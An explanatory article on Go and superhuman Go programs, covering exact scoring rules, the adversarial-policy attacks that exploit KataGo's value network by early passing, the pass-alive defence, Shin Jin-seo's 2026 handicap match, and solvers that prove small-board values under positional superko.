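# Exact Game Rules and Learned Value Networks in Superhuman Go Programs

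## Go and the programs that play it

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China more than two thousand years ago. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other. The rules are short, but the game has roughly 10^172 possible positions, far more than any computer could examine, and until about 2015 programs played it poorly. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals. Its successors play better than any human, and professionals now train with them.

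A superhuman Go program has two sources of information about who is winning. Once a game is over, the rules of Go determine the result exactly. During the game, the program relies on a neural network trained to estimate the result, and the estimate can be badly wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that regularly beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, although human amateurs beat those opponents. A win under the exact rules may therefore be weaker evidence that the winner's moves were good than it seems.

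### The game

The standard board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone of their colour on one of the 361 intersections, called points. Black goes first. A stone stays where it was placed until the opponent captures it or the game ends.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and one in the corner has two. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones from the board. A group with only one liberty is in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture it on the next move unless its owner prevents it.

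Captures can produce a loop. Suppose Black captures a single White stone, and the capturing stone is now in atari. White could recapture and restore the earlier position, then Black could capture again, and so on forever. Players call this shape a ko, and the rules forbid the immediate recapture. White must first play elsewhere, ideally making a threat so large that Black has to answer it, and may then retake the ko.

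Whether a group survives usually depends on its eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small patch of them, that a group surrounds. If a Black group has one eye, White can fill every liberty on the outside and then play into the eye, taking the last liberty and capturing the group. If the group has two separate eyes, White can't capture it this way, because a White stone played into one eye would have no liberties and the group would still have a liberty in the other. A group that has two eyes, or can always get them, is alive. A group is dead if its owner cannot save it even by moving first. Experienced players seldom play out the capture of a dead group. They leave the stones on the board and agree to remove them at the end, but the formal rules of computer Go have no equivalent of this agreement.

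Two opposing groups, neither with two eyes, can also share their last liberties so that whoever plays there first loses their own stones. Both players then leave the area alone and both groups live, which is called seki. More often, when two such groups are trying to capture each other, the one with more liberties wins the race. A single miscount of liberties in a big race can lose the game.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Moving first is an advantage, so White receives compensation called komi, typically 6.5 or 7.5 points, where the half point prevents ties. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with two or more handicap stones on the board, and White gives up most or all of the komi. Players therefore also measure differences in strength in stones, and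 may call one player "two stones stronger" than another.

### How a program chooses a move

A typical position has about 200 legal moves, each with about as many replies, so a program cannot follow them all to the end of the game. It needs a way to pick out the few moves worth considering and a way to assess a position without playing it out.

Modern programs get both from a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of numbers that are adjusted by training on examples. The policy network takes the board as input and assigns a probability to each possible next move, including passing. The value network takes the same board and estimates the chance of winning. AlphaGo used two separate networks. In KataGo they are two outputs, or heads, of a single network, but they are still called the policy and value networks.

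Monte Carlo tree search combines the policy network's move ratings with value estimates. The program starts from the current position and follows a line of moves, preferring those that the policy network rates as likely or that have turned out well so far, while giving some preference to moves it has hardly tried. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the program runs the network on it once and includes the resulting value estimate in the running average of every position along the line. If the line reaches the end of a game, the program uses the result given by the rules instead. This procedure is called a visit. The program repeats it hundreds or thousands of times, the visits concentrate on a few promising moves, and the program normally plays the move with the most visits. A program that plays "without search" picks its move directly from the policy network.

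Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, because looking a few moves ahead often shows that a plausible move is bad. It helps less when the network misjudges every position of a certain kind, because its estimates of later positions are then wrong too, and averaging them does not correct the error.

The training examples come from self-play, in which the program plays many games against itself, using tree search for both sides, and scores each one by the rules. As Wang and colleagues describe the procedure for KataGo, training then adjusts the policy network to imitate the search's choices and the value network to predict which side won. The improved networks make the search stronger, the stronger search produces better games, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to tell the program which moves are good. Its information about winning ultimately comes from the scores of finished games,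 and only from the kinds of position that its own play reaches.

### From AlphaGo to KataGo

The AlphaGo of 2016 learned first from human games and then from self-play. It beat Lee 4–1 that March, and commentators initially took one of its moves in the second game for a mistake. Lee's only win came after three losses (Fortune, *korean player beats alphago*, 2016). A stronger version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against professionals around New Year 2017, then beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked human, 3–0 in May. Later that year, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero extended the same method to chess and to shogi, its Japanese relative.

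DeepMind described these programs in papers but did not release them, so others rebuilt them. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto published Leela Zero, an open version of AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. Facebook's AI researchers released ELF OpenGo, another open reimplementation, in 2018. David Wu released KataGo in February 2019, with changes to the network and training process that greatly reduced the computation needed for training. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo after only 513 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). By the time of their experiments, they report, its networks had been trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days.

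Most of the later evidence concerns KataGo, which is still under development. Its latest release is version 1.18.2, of 30 August 2026. Each release consists of the search software. Users download the network separately, according to the notes for an earlier version, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*. Volunteers keep training new networks by donating computer time. KataGo's playing strength may therefore differ considerably between users.

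### How strong the programs are

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which turns results between players into a single number for each. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A in a game against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A rating lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of games, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. A program's rating also depends on how long it searches, so researchers state the number of visits per move along with the name of the network. The same KataGo network plays much better with 4,096 visits per move than with 1.

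Placing programs on the human scale is harder, because strong professionals rarely play them on even terms any more. The best direct evidence is ELF OpenGo's record of 20 wins in 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a program with an 86% chance of winning each game would win 20 in a row about one time in twenty. But even that pessimistic estimate corresponds to a lead of roughly 300 Elo points over some of the best players alive. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo and has since trained for far longer.

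Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits per move are enough to make the strongest KataGo network of 2022 much stronger than the best humans. They describe the network without any search as competitive with top professionals in one place and comparable to a top-100 European player in another. Those are different levels, which suggests that such comparisons are rough.

Another weakness of the argument from ELF OpenGo is its assumption that KataGo beats professionals if it beats a program that beats them. Elo ratings rest on the same assumption, because one number per player cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The assumption holds well enough among ordinary players, but Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo and lose to amateurs. "Superhuman" in Go therefore means stronger than any human against the opponents a player normally meets.

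### Shin Jin-seo's match with two stones

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match in Seoul. Shin received two stones in every game, and the time rules also favoured him. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers set these terms to give the two sides a roughly equal chance. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, so the result looks like a reversal of the past decade.

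Shin had a considerable time advantage, with five hours per game followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Such limits matter. A player quoted in Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go* lost to a program even with two handicap stones, and later narrowly won a match in which the program had a 20-second limit and he had unlimited time.

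Shin lost the opening game on 17 July by resignation after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. 羊城晚报 values his two-stone handicap at about 17 points, while 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong report drawing on the Yonhap news agency, puts him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game. KataGo therefore overcame the whole lead in the first game and won back some 13 points in the second and about 7 in the third. These margins probably understate KataGo's strength from an even start, since a player who is ahead will give up a few points to keep the position simple. Shin played this way, with little heavy fighting in the last game.

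Taken at face value, the match puts KataGo about two stones above the best human when it has 20 seconds to think. Three games are too few to measure that lead precisely. If KataGo's true chance at this handicap were 70% per game, Shin would still win about one match in five. But the result is evidence against the lead some people had expected, which was so large that two stones would hardly matter. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Master three stones stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee, and KataGo is very likely much stronger than Master. Differences in stones measured between two programs may not carry over to games against humans. Shin, who has learned a great deal from AI, may also be much stronger than Lee was in 2016.

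None of this suggests that a human could now win on even terms. The Korea Times (2021) reported that Lee, too, received two stones in the first and third games of his match against HanDol, a program from the Korean company NHN, and that HanDol won the second game, which was played on even terms.

信報財經新聞 also gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the last game. Such figures normally come from a Go program and assume that both sides will play about as well as the program does. Shin had started the first game with the same two stones and lost.

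Shin won the third game by 11.5 points, and anyone who applies the scoring procedure to the final board will get the same margin, regardless of who played or how well. The 99%, however, depends on a network's training and on a guess about how the game will continue, so a differently trained network could give another figure. The exact margin measures only the result of the whole game, so any judgment of a single move has to come from another source.

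## What the rules decide exactly: scoring a finished game

Exact scoring computes the result of a finished game from the final board by a fixed procedure, without judgment. Self-play training depends on exact scoring because it produces far more games than human referees could score. Wang and colleagues count about 57 million self-play games in the training of the strongest KataGo network of 2022.

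Human players judge which stones are dead and remove them before counting, while the formal rules count every stone. Wang and colleagues trained a program that used this difference to beat KataGo almost every time. Many Go players replied that KataGo had won those games.

### The Tromp-Taylor rules

Programs commonly play by ten rules that Tromp and Taylor published in *The game of Go*. Tromp and Taylor reworded the New Zealand rules, a simple version of the Chinese rules, without mentioning eyes, territory or dead stones.

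On each turn a player either passes or places a stone on an empty point. After placing a stone, the player removes all enemy stones that have no liberties, then any of their own that have none, so suicide is legal. A move may not recreate any earlier position of the whole board. This ban is called positional superko, and it extends the ko rule to longer loops. Two passes in a row end the game, and scoring then takes four steps:

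1. Leave every stone where it is. No stone counts as dead.
2. Divide the empty points into regions. Two empty points belong to the same region if a path of empty points along the lines connects them.
3. Check which stones border each region. If they are all one colour, the region counts for that player. If both colours border it, it counts for neither.
4. Add up each player's stones and regions, and add komi to White's total. The higher total wins.

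As a formula, the score of colour c before komi is

$$\text{score}(c) = |S_c| + \sum_{R \,:\, \partial R = \{c\}} |R|$$

where S_c is the set of stones of colour c on the board, and the sum covers every empty region R that only stones of colour c border. Counting stones and surrounded points together like this is called area scoring.

In a finished game on a 5×5 board with columns A to E and no komi, Black has filled column C and White has filled column D. Columns A and B form an empty region of ten points that borders only Black, and column E is an empty region of five points that borders only White. Black scores 5 stones plus 10 empty points, White scores 5 stones plus 5 empty points, and Black wins 15–10.

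Now suppose that White also has a stone at B3, and that both players consider it dead. In this diagram X is Black and O is White:

```
     A B C D E
  5  . . X O .
  4  . . X O .
  3  . O X O .
  2  . . X O .
  1  . . X O .
```

If both players pass here, the nine empty points on the left still form one region, but it now borders a white stone as well as Black's wall, so it counts for neither player. Black scores only the 5 stones of the wall. White scores 11, from 6 stones and the 5 empty points in column E. The white stone on the left, which nobody expected to survive, changes the result from a 15–10 win for Black to an 11–5 win for White.

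### How people count the same board

Two people playing this game would score it 15–10. When a game between humans ends, the players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they can't agree, they play on until the position is clear, or a referee decides.

Tromp and Taylor allow for this with an optional shortcut, described in a comment on their rules. Players who would rather not play out obvious captures may end the game after two passes by agreeing which points to empty. If they don't agree, they can continue, and four consecutive passes end the game with the board as it stands. Taylor argued that a computer or a game theorist needs only the ten core rules, and worried that the "free removal" of stones puzzles beginners and drives some of them away.

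Under area scoring, the shortcut saves time without changing the score. Black could capture the stone at B3 by playing at A3, B2 and B4 while White passed. These moves fill three points of Black's area, but each new stone counts the same as the empty point it covers, so the score is again 15–10.

Territory scoring, the traditional Japanese method, counts surrounded empty points and captured stones, but not the stones left on the board. If the players agree that the stone at B3 is dead, Black gets 10 points for territory and 1 for the prisoner, 11 in total. If Black has to spend three moves capturing the stone while White passes, the total drops to 8. Territory scoring therefore needs the players to agree on which stones are dead.

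KataGo's rules document describes a way to automate this kind of scoring. After the players stop, two cleanup phases follow in which they can capture dead stones. In the second phase, each player receives a point for every move they make, which would give Black back the three lost points.

### Pass-alive groups and Benson's algorithm

A scoring procedure can remove some dead stones without using judgment if the group surrounding them is pass-alive, meaning that the opponent cannot capture it even if its owner passes every turn. In 1976, David Benson published an algorithm that finds all such groups from the board position, without looking ahead or estimating anything.

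The algorithm finds Black's pass-alive groups by examining the regions that Black's stones enclose, including any white stones inside them. A region is vital to a group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group. The algorithm removes from consideration every group with fewer than two vital regions, and then every region that borders a removed group. Removing a region may leave another group with fewer than two, so the algorithm repeats both steps until nothing changes. The groups that remain are pass-alive. White cannot completely fill either of a group's last two vital regions, because the final stone would have no liberty while the group would still have one in the other region.

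This standard is much stricter than what players mean by "alive". Without the stone at B3, Black's wall in column C would not be pass-alive, because if Black only passed, White could fill nine of the ten points on the left and then capture the whole wall by playing on the tenth. Most players would still call the wall safe, because Black can make two eyes on the left if White invades.

Four more black stones, at A2, B2, A4 and B4, would divide the left side into three two-point regions, each vital to the wall. White could then no longer capture the wall, even with unlimited free moves.

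### The rules KataGo trained with

KataGo's modified Tromp-Taylor rules remove enemy stones from a player's pass-alive territory before counting. A region is pass-alive territory if all of that player's groups bordering it are pass-alive and at most one point in the region doesn't touch any of them. The game also ends automatically once every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive group or to pass-alive territory. Wang and colleagues used these rules in all their experiments, with a komi of 6.5.

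The modification makes a difference only where the surrounding group is pass-alive. On the 5×5 board, Black and White would score as follows:

| Final board | Tromp-Taylor | Modified Tromp-Taylor | Players agree on dead stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two walls only | 15–10 | 15–10 | 15–10 |
| White stone added at B3 | 5–11 | 5–11 | 15–10 |
| White stone at B3, black stones at A2, B2, A4 and B4 | 13–11 | 15–10 | 15–10 |

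In the last row, the point A3 borders both colours, so under the unmodified rules it counts for neither player, and the white stone counts for White. The modified rules remove the white stone before scoring. In the middle row they leave it on the board, because Black's wall is not pass-alive.

During training, KataGo varied the scoring method, the ko rule and several other details from game to game, and gave the network the current rules as part of its input. David Wu told Wang and colleagues that the modified Tromp-Taylor rules made up "a few %" of the training games. The share rises to 10 or even 20% if one includes games that differed only in details such as the ko rule. The network had therefore trained on millions of games with essentially these rules, but most of its training games used others.

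### The passing attack

Wang and colleagues trained programs only to beat one fixed opponent. They call such a program an adversary and its opponent the victim. Their first adversary learned from games against KataGo playing without search. They estimate that its training took 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It then won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which also played without search.

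The adversary secures one corner of the board and lets KataGo surround nearly everything else. Then it scatters stones through KataGo's area, where a competent opponent could easily capture most of them. Eventually KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends.

The final board is a large version of the one with the white stone at B3. The adversary's corner contains no KataGo stones, so it counts in full. KataGo's much larger area borders the adversary's scattered stones, so the empty points in that area count for neither player. KataGo's groups aren't pass-alive yet, so the modified rules don't remove any stones.

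The adversary's corner is not pass-alive either. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, explained in a Reddit thread started by xutw21 in 2022 that the corner counts only because it contains no enemy stone. He said that a single KataGo stone there, even a hopeless one, would have stopped the corner from counting, and KataGo, playing White, would have won through komi.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games to find out how KataGo went wrong. KataGo lost the 247 games in which it passed and won the three in which it did not. After its last move in each game, its value network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, although it won only 1.2% of the games. Its predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

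Just before the pass, KataGo's high estimate of its winning chances was largely justified. The researchers concede on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that KataGo was right "in a way", since it could easily have captured most of the scattered stones and won decisively. Its mistake was to pass first, which let the adversary end the game on a board where KataGo was far behind, and KataGo's estimate did not reflect this.

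The adversary's own network evaluated these endings very accurately, predicting a win rate of 98.6% when the actual rate was 98.8%. Its score predictions had a mean squared error of 3.18, compared with 49,742 for KataGo's, or typical errors of about 2 points and 223 points. A neural network can therefore learn to evaluate such positions with a small amount of training on the right games. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's errors come from its own training, because games against the adversary look very different from those KataGo played against itself.

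Simpler opponents could exploit the same weakness. A script that played random moves around the edge of the board, and passed when passing would win, beat KataGo in 45% of the games in which KataGo had Black and did not search. An older KataGo network lost every such game, and also lost every game to a script that played random legal moves anywhere. These scripts won mostly through komi and almost never as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points, so it had learned more than random play. Even so, a researcher who was a novice at Go beat it overwhelmingly.

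### Why a little search stops it

The attack works only when KataGo hardly looks ahead. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. An improved version of the adversary, which spent much more computation on predicting KataGo's replies, still won 88% of its games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. At 32 visits and above, neither version could exploit KataGo.

Search helps here because it scores finished games by the rules instead of relying on the network. When it tries a pass followed by a pass from the opponent, the game ends in a heavy loss, so another move looks better. Search can correct this misjudgment unusually easily because the end of the game is only two moves away.

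The researchers estimate that KataGo needs about 128 visits to be superhuman, and that at 8 visits it would be somewhere in the world's top 500. The passing attack as they finally reported it therefore never beat a superhuman opponent. The first version of their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, had claimed a win rate of over 50% against a KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman". The later figures are much lower and fit better with a finding attributed to Wu. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, Wu could make the bare network pass wrongly, but the error disappeared with even a tiny amount of search.

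### A defence, and the losses it caused

Wang and colleagues also tested a more direct remedy, the pass-alive defence, which forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The defence also forbids moves inside that territory, because KataGo might otherwise fill in its own eyes when it cannot pass. KataGo therefore has to keep playing until almost nothing on the board is unsettled.

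The defence stopped the attack, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in one test and all 1,600 in another. This confirmed that the early pass had caused the losses, since KataGo won easily once it had to play on. The defence made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The defended program won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits, a difference of about 30 Elo points.

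But passing can be the best move when the alternative is to play first in a seki. Wang and colleagues show a finished game with a seki in the lower left corner and KataGo to move as Black. The undefended program, with 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points. The defended program is not allowed to pass, so it plays into the seki, loses its stones there, and loses the game by 25.5 points, which is 34 points worse.

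This weakness was also exploitable. The researchers trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random settings, and it learned to set up such sekis repeatedly. It lost to the undefended KataGo but consistently beat the defended one, whose simple rule against passing too early caused it to lose by not passing at all.

The defence also makes KataGo play on in clearly decided games, which human opponents find tiresome. It relies on knowledge of Go that people wrote into the program, which an AlphaZero-style program is supposed to do without. It did not make KataGo secure, either. When Wang and colleagues repeated their training against the defended program, they found the cyclic attack, which involves no early pass and also works when KataGo searches deeply.

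### Did KataGo really lose?

Many Go players thought KataGo had won the published games. "The pass is correct, and Katago wins this game with the maximum score possible," wrote one commenter in xutw21's thread. Another, who gave their rank as 6 dan, had never heard of the rules used and called the research worthless. In the Online Go Server (OGS) forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One* (2022), a player objected that the researchers hadn't beaten KataGo: "they just beat the server, or the ruleset or whichever it is." Every rule set on that server includes a phase for removing dead stones, and one member reported that the server scored the published game without difficulty under Chinese rules.

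The critics are right about how people would score these boards. Some of them also made a separate claim about why KataGo passed. They argued that KataGo was built for human users, who expect it to stop when the outcome is clear. In their view, it passed because it was playing by human rules, and the researchers then scored the game by different ones.

Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo was not playing by human rules. They had switched off the option that encourages it to pass when a game seems nearly over, along with similar options. They also gave the network the modified Tromp-Taylor rules as input, which were part of its training. A co-author added in the LessWrong discussion that KataGo would not have won the sample games under any area-scoring rules it had ever supported, because its territory was not pass-alive.

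Kellin Pelrine, a strong player and early sceptic, at first suggested on Reddit that the attack targeted the documentation of the rules more than the network. Pelrine argued that KataGo had learned that it need not capture stones in pass-alive territory, and that the researchers were now punishing it for not capturing them. Gleave replied that the researchers had not changed KataGo's scoring code, and that "pass-alive" is far stricter than the everyday sense of safe territory. After going through the definitions, Pelrine agreed that there was "something more than just an exploit against the rules" and later joined the research as its Go expert.

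The effect of search is better evidence than any of these arguments about training. If KataGo had passed because it was following human conventions, a deeper search under the same settings should not have changed its move, but the attack stopped working when KataGo searched with 32 visits. A LessWrong commenter who had called the attack only a difference in rules withdrew the claim for this reason. The program had the right rules and applied them correctly once its search reached the end of the game, but its network had not learned what those rules imply in this kind of position.

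The mixed training may still have contributed to that failure. In KataGo's territory-scoring games, an early pass is fairly harmless because the cleanup phases give both players time to capture dead stones. Under area scoring, the same pass can end the game for good. A network trained on both scoring rules might confuse them in an unfamiliar position, even though its input includes the rules.

One LessWrong commenter accepted this account of the weakness but saw no reason to fix it. The commenter argued that the network's task is to suggest moves for the search, that the search catches the error, and that hardly anyone uses KataGo with so few visits. Training the network to recognise such traps might also make it slightly weaker in ordinary games, or more annoying to play against. This is a reasonable defence of KataGo as a product, but it is less reassuring about the value network, which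 gave KataGo a near-certain chance of winning games that it was about to lose.

People had tricked programs in a similar way before. A former OGS moderator recalled in the forum thread that a cheat had once found a way to make a bot pass too early and used it on several accounts. The moderator shut down the affected bots for a few days until their operator made an easy fix.

### What an exact score guarantees

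An exact score guarantees that the result agrees with the written rule, so the adversary's 1,047 wins are valid under that rule even though it played badly.

Exact scoring does not guarantee that the written rule matches what players mean by winning. For most players, the winner is whoever would come out ahead if both sides continued sensibly, and they stop as soon as they can see who that is. Under the formal rules, two passes end the game even if the position is unsettled. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, point out that this difference disappears in perfect play. They use area scoring and count all remaining stones as alive. Capturing dead stones in one's own area does not lower one's score, so a perfect player captures them before passing, and the two standards give different winners only when someone passes too soon.

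A single early pass can make the final score differ from Benson's analysis. In Kharma and Schintke's example, on a 3×3 board with a komi of 4.5, Black's stones are pass-alive and Benson's analysis assigns Black all nine points. But Black has just passed without removing the white stones. White also passes, the count is 3–3, and White wins through komi. Benson's algorithm is correct that White can never capture Black's group, but to own the surrounding points, Black had to capture the white stones on them before the game ended.

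KataGo's definition of pass-alive territory can give odd results. According to its rules document, a player's region may qualify but lose that status when the player adds a stone on its one interior point. Wu kept the definition because it is simple and easy to program. A score based on it is still exact, since the same board always gives the same result.

A program could score games more as people do by deciding which stones are dead. KataGo already has an extra network output for this and uses it to propose dead stones on Go servers. In ordinary games, the result would usually match what the players expected. But the score would depend on a trained estimate, and an opponent who misled that estimate might win on a board that the written rules and any human player would score as a loss.

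## The exact value of an unfinished position

Because the rules score every finished board, they also fix the value of every unfinished position, at least in principle. The game value of a position is the result when both sides play perfectly from there on. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, point out that every game without hidden information has such a value, and that a computer could find it by working backwards from the ends of games. Written as Black's margin of victory, the value v of a position s is

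$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \text{Black's score} - \text{White's score} & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max_m v(s \cdot m) & \text{if Black is to move} \\ \min_m v(s \cdot m) & \text{if White is to move} \end{cases}$$

where m runs over the legal moves, including a pass, and s·m is the position after the move. Superko guarantees that the calculation ends, since every new stone has to create a board that has not occurred before and there are only finitely many boards.

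The value can differ from the score even on a nearly finished board. On this 5×5 board White has just passed, it is Black's turn, and there is no komi:

```
     A B C D E
  5  . . X O .
  4  X X X O .
  3  . O X O .
  2  X X X O .
  1  . . X O .
```

If Black passes too, the game ends and Black wins 13–11 under the Tromp-Taylor rules. If Black first captures the white stone by playing at A3, the result is 15–10. Neither player can improve on that afterwards, because Black's stones are pass-alive and White can always make two eyes in column E. The current board therefore scores 2 points for Black, but the game value of the position is 5.

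A computer can score a finished board almost instantly. To find the game value of an unfinished one, it generally has to search through the possible continuations, which is infeasible for nearly every position on a 19×19 board. A value network produces an estimate in a fraction of a second, but with no guarantee that the estimate is close to the game value. With a komi that prevents ties, every position is a certain win for one side under perfect play, so a win rate of 60% reflects imperfect play or imperfect knowledge.

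### The size of the problem

The usual figure of 10^172 positions counts every way the 361 points can each be empty, black or white. The rules require every group to have a liberty, and about 1.2% of these arrangements meet that requirement. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the number of legal positions as roughly 2×10^170.

Even this number is too low a measure of the difficulty under superko, because the legal moves depend on which boards have already occurred. The 2×2 board has only 57 legal positions, but Tromp and Farnebäck count 386,356,909,593 different games on it.

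Complexity theorists study how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size, so they consider Go on boards of any size. In the 1980s, J. M. Robson proved that Go without a general ban on repetition is complete for exponential time, so the running time of any program that can solve every position must grow exponentially on the hardest ones. Robson also showed that a ban on repetition makes chess and checkers even harder, but the method did not work for Go.

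In November 2026, Bläser and Czerner's *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* made the first progress on this question in about 40 years. It proved that Go with positional superko is complete for exponential space, so the memory needed for the hardest positions also grows exponentially. In this version of the problem, the solver receives the position and a compact circuit that computes whether any given board has already occurred in the game. The paper leaves open whether the result also holds if the earlier boards are listed one by one, or if the solver receives only the position.

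These results concern the hardest positions on ever larger boards. They rule out a general method for quickly finding the winner on every board, but a particular 19×19 position could still be easy to solve.

### How a solver proves a win

Solvers usually break the search for a value into yes-or-no questions. To show that a board is worth 12 points to Black, a solver proves that Black wins with a komi of 11.5 and that White wins with a komi of 12.5.

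A proof that Black wins is a tree of moves. The tree needs only one winning move at each of Black's turns, but at each of White's turns it must include every legal move, even those no sensible opponent would play. Each branch ends in a finished game that Black has won, or in a position where a fixed test guarantees the win.

Strong play doesn't prove a position's exact value. Van der Werf and Winands (2009), in *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, observed that programs using tree search already seemed close to perfect on 6×6 and 7×7 boards. No one had proved the value of either board, because those programs ignored unlikely moves, which a proof must cover.

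Kharma and Schintke's solver, Sanko, uses proof-number search. For each undecided position, it keeps one number that estimates the work left to prove a win and another that estimates the work left to disprove it. It repeatedly follows the line that appears to need the least work, and updates the numbers as the search continues.

### Why superko makes old results unsafe

Different orders of moves often lead to the same board, so solvers save a great deal of work by storing each board's result in a table and reusing it. Under superko, this can give wrong answers. A capture may be legal after one order of moves but illegal after another that included the board the capture would recreate. The winner can therefore differ even though the stones are in the same places.

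A solver could store the whole game history with each result, but histories rarely match, so it could rarely reuse a stored result. Van der Werf's solver, MIGOS, solved the 4×4 board in seconds under the simple ko rule, but took 1.1 hours under situational superko, which forbids repeating a board position only if the same player is to move.

Randall, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Work Search*, dealt with this by replaying a stored proof along the new route to check that its moves were still legal. They were the first to solve 5×5 Go under positional superko. Larger proofs take longer to replay. Kharma and Schintke found a much faster test, which relies on a difference between the winner and the loser.

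Suppose the solver has proved that Black wins from some board, and then reaches the same board by a new route. If the new history makes one of White's moves illegal, White has only lost an option and the proof still holds. If it makes one of Black's moves illegal, the proof may fail. That can happen only when a board that Black creates in the proof has already occurred on the new route. For a stored proof T with winner w, and a new history H′, Kharma and Schintke prove that T remains valid if

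$$B_w(T) \cap H' = \varnothing, \qquad X(T) \subseteq H', \qquad \mathrm{cap}_w(H') \cap \mathrm{terr}(T) = \varnothing$$

B_w(T) is the set of boards that the winner creates in the proof, so the first condition keeps the winner's moves legal. X(T) contains the earlier boards that made some of the loser's moves illegal when the solver built the proof. The new history must also contain these boards, or the loser would gain moves that the proof doesn't answer. The last condition requires that the new history contain no captures of the winner's stones in territory that the solver awarded to the winner without search.

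Sanko stores only a short summary of the set of boards, which can raise false alarms but never misses a real conflict. A false alarm causes some extra search. On the 3×7 board, the solver needed 112 million search steps with the test and 664 billion without it.

### Benson's analysis under superko

Solvers also save time by ending a branch once they can tell who owns the territory. Benson's algorithm isn't quite enough under superko, because the rule may forbid Black to capture the white stones left inside the territory.

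Kharma and Schintke therefore require that no black stone was captured earlier on a point of that territory, because putting a stone back there could repeat an earlier board position. They also require that Black has not just passed, which was Black's mistake in their 3×3 example. Finally, they replace Benson's vital regions with a stricter kind, in which the points under enemy stones must also touch the group. Otherwise Black might capture those stones and open a point from which White could start again.

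Under superko, a player may need to fill their own eye to win. This is never useful under the simple ko rule, so solvers normally skip such moves. On the 1×12 board with a komi of 1.5, Sanko found Black's win only when its search included them. In one proof, Black fills an eye at move 31 and White immediately captures three stones. Black needs this sacrifice to win because it changes which board positions can recur later.

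### The boards solved so far

Sanko solved the 5×5 board in 16 minutes with six threads, while Randall and colleagues needed 5.25 hours with six processes. Part of the gain comes from hardware, because Kharma and Schintke used a server and Randall's team used a four-core laptop. But Sanko was also 58 times as fast on the 4×4 board when each program used one thread, which suggests that the method accounts for most of the gain.

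Kharma and Schintke also found the first values under positional superko for 23 further boards, 11 of which nobody had solved under any rules. Van der Werf and Winands had solved many of the others with the simple ko rule, known as basic ko, and compared their results with earlier human analysis. All the values below are Black's winning margin without komi:

| Board | Human analysis | Basic ko | Positional superko |
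|---|---|---|---|
| 3×7 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| 4×6 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4×7 | 4 | 28 | 12 |
| 5×5 | not compared | 25 | 25 |
| 5×6 | 0 or 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3×10 | not compared | at least 6 | 8 |

The human analysts were wrong on all four boards in the comparison, even though the boards are tiny. On 3×7, they believed that Black wins by 5 points. MIGOS also found a 5-point win when it searched 23 moves ahead, and its answer didn't change until it searched 39 moves ahead and found that Black can capture everything. An evaluation can therefore stay the same as the search gets much deeper and still be far from the game value.

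Solving a board in this sense gives a strategy for play from the empty board, but not the value of every position that bad play might produce. The results also depend on the solver being free of bugs. Kharma and Schintke compared Sanko with slower reference methods about 78,000 times without finding a mismatch, and they released the program so that others can repeat the runs. They could not produce a certificate for another program to check, because nobody yet knows how to write one compactly when a proof depends on the game's history.

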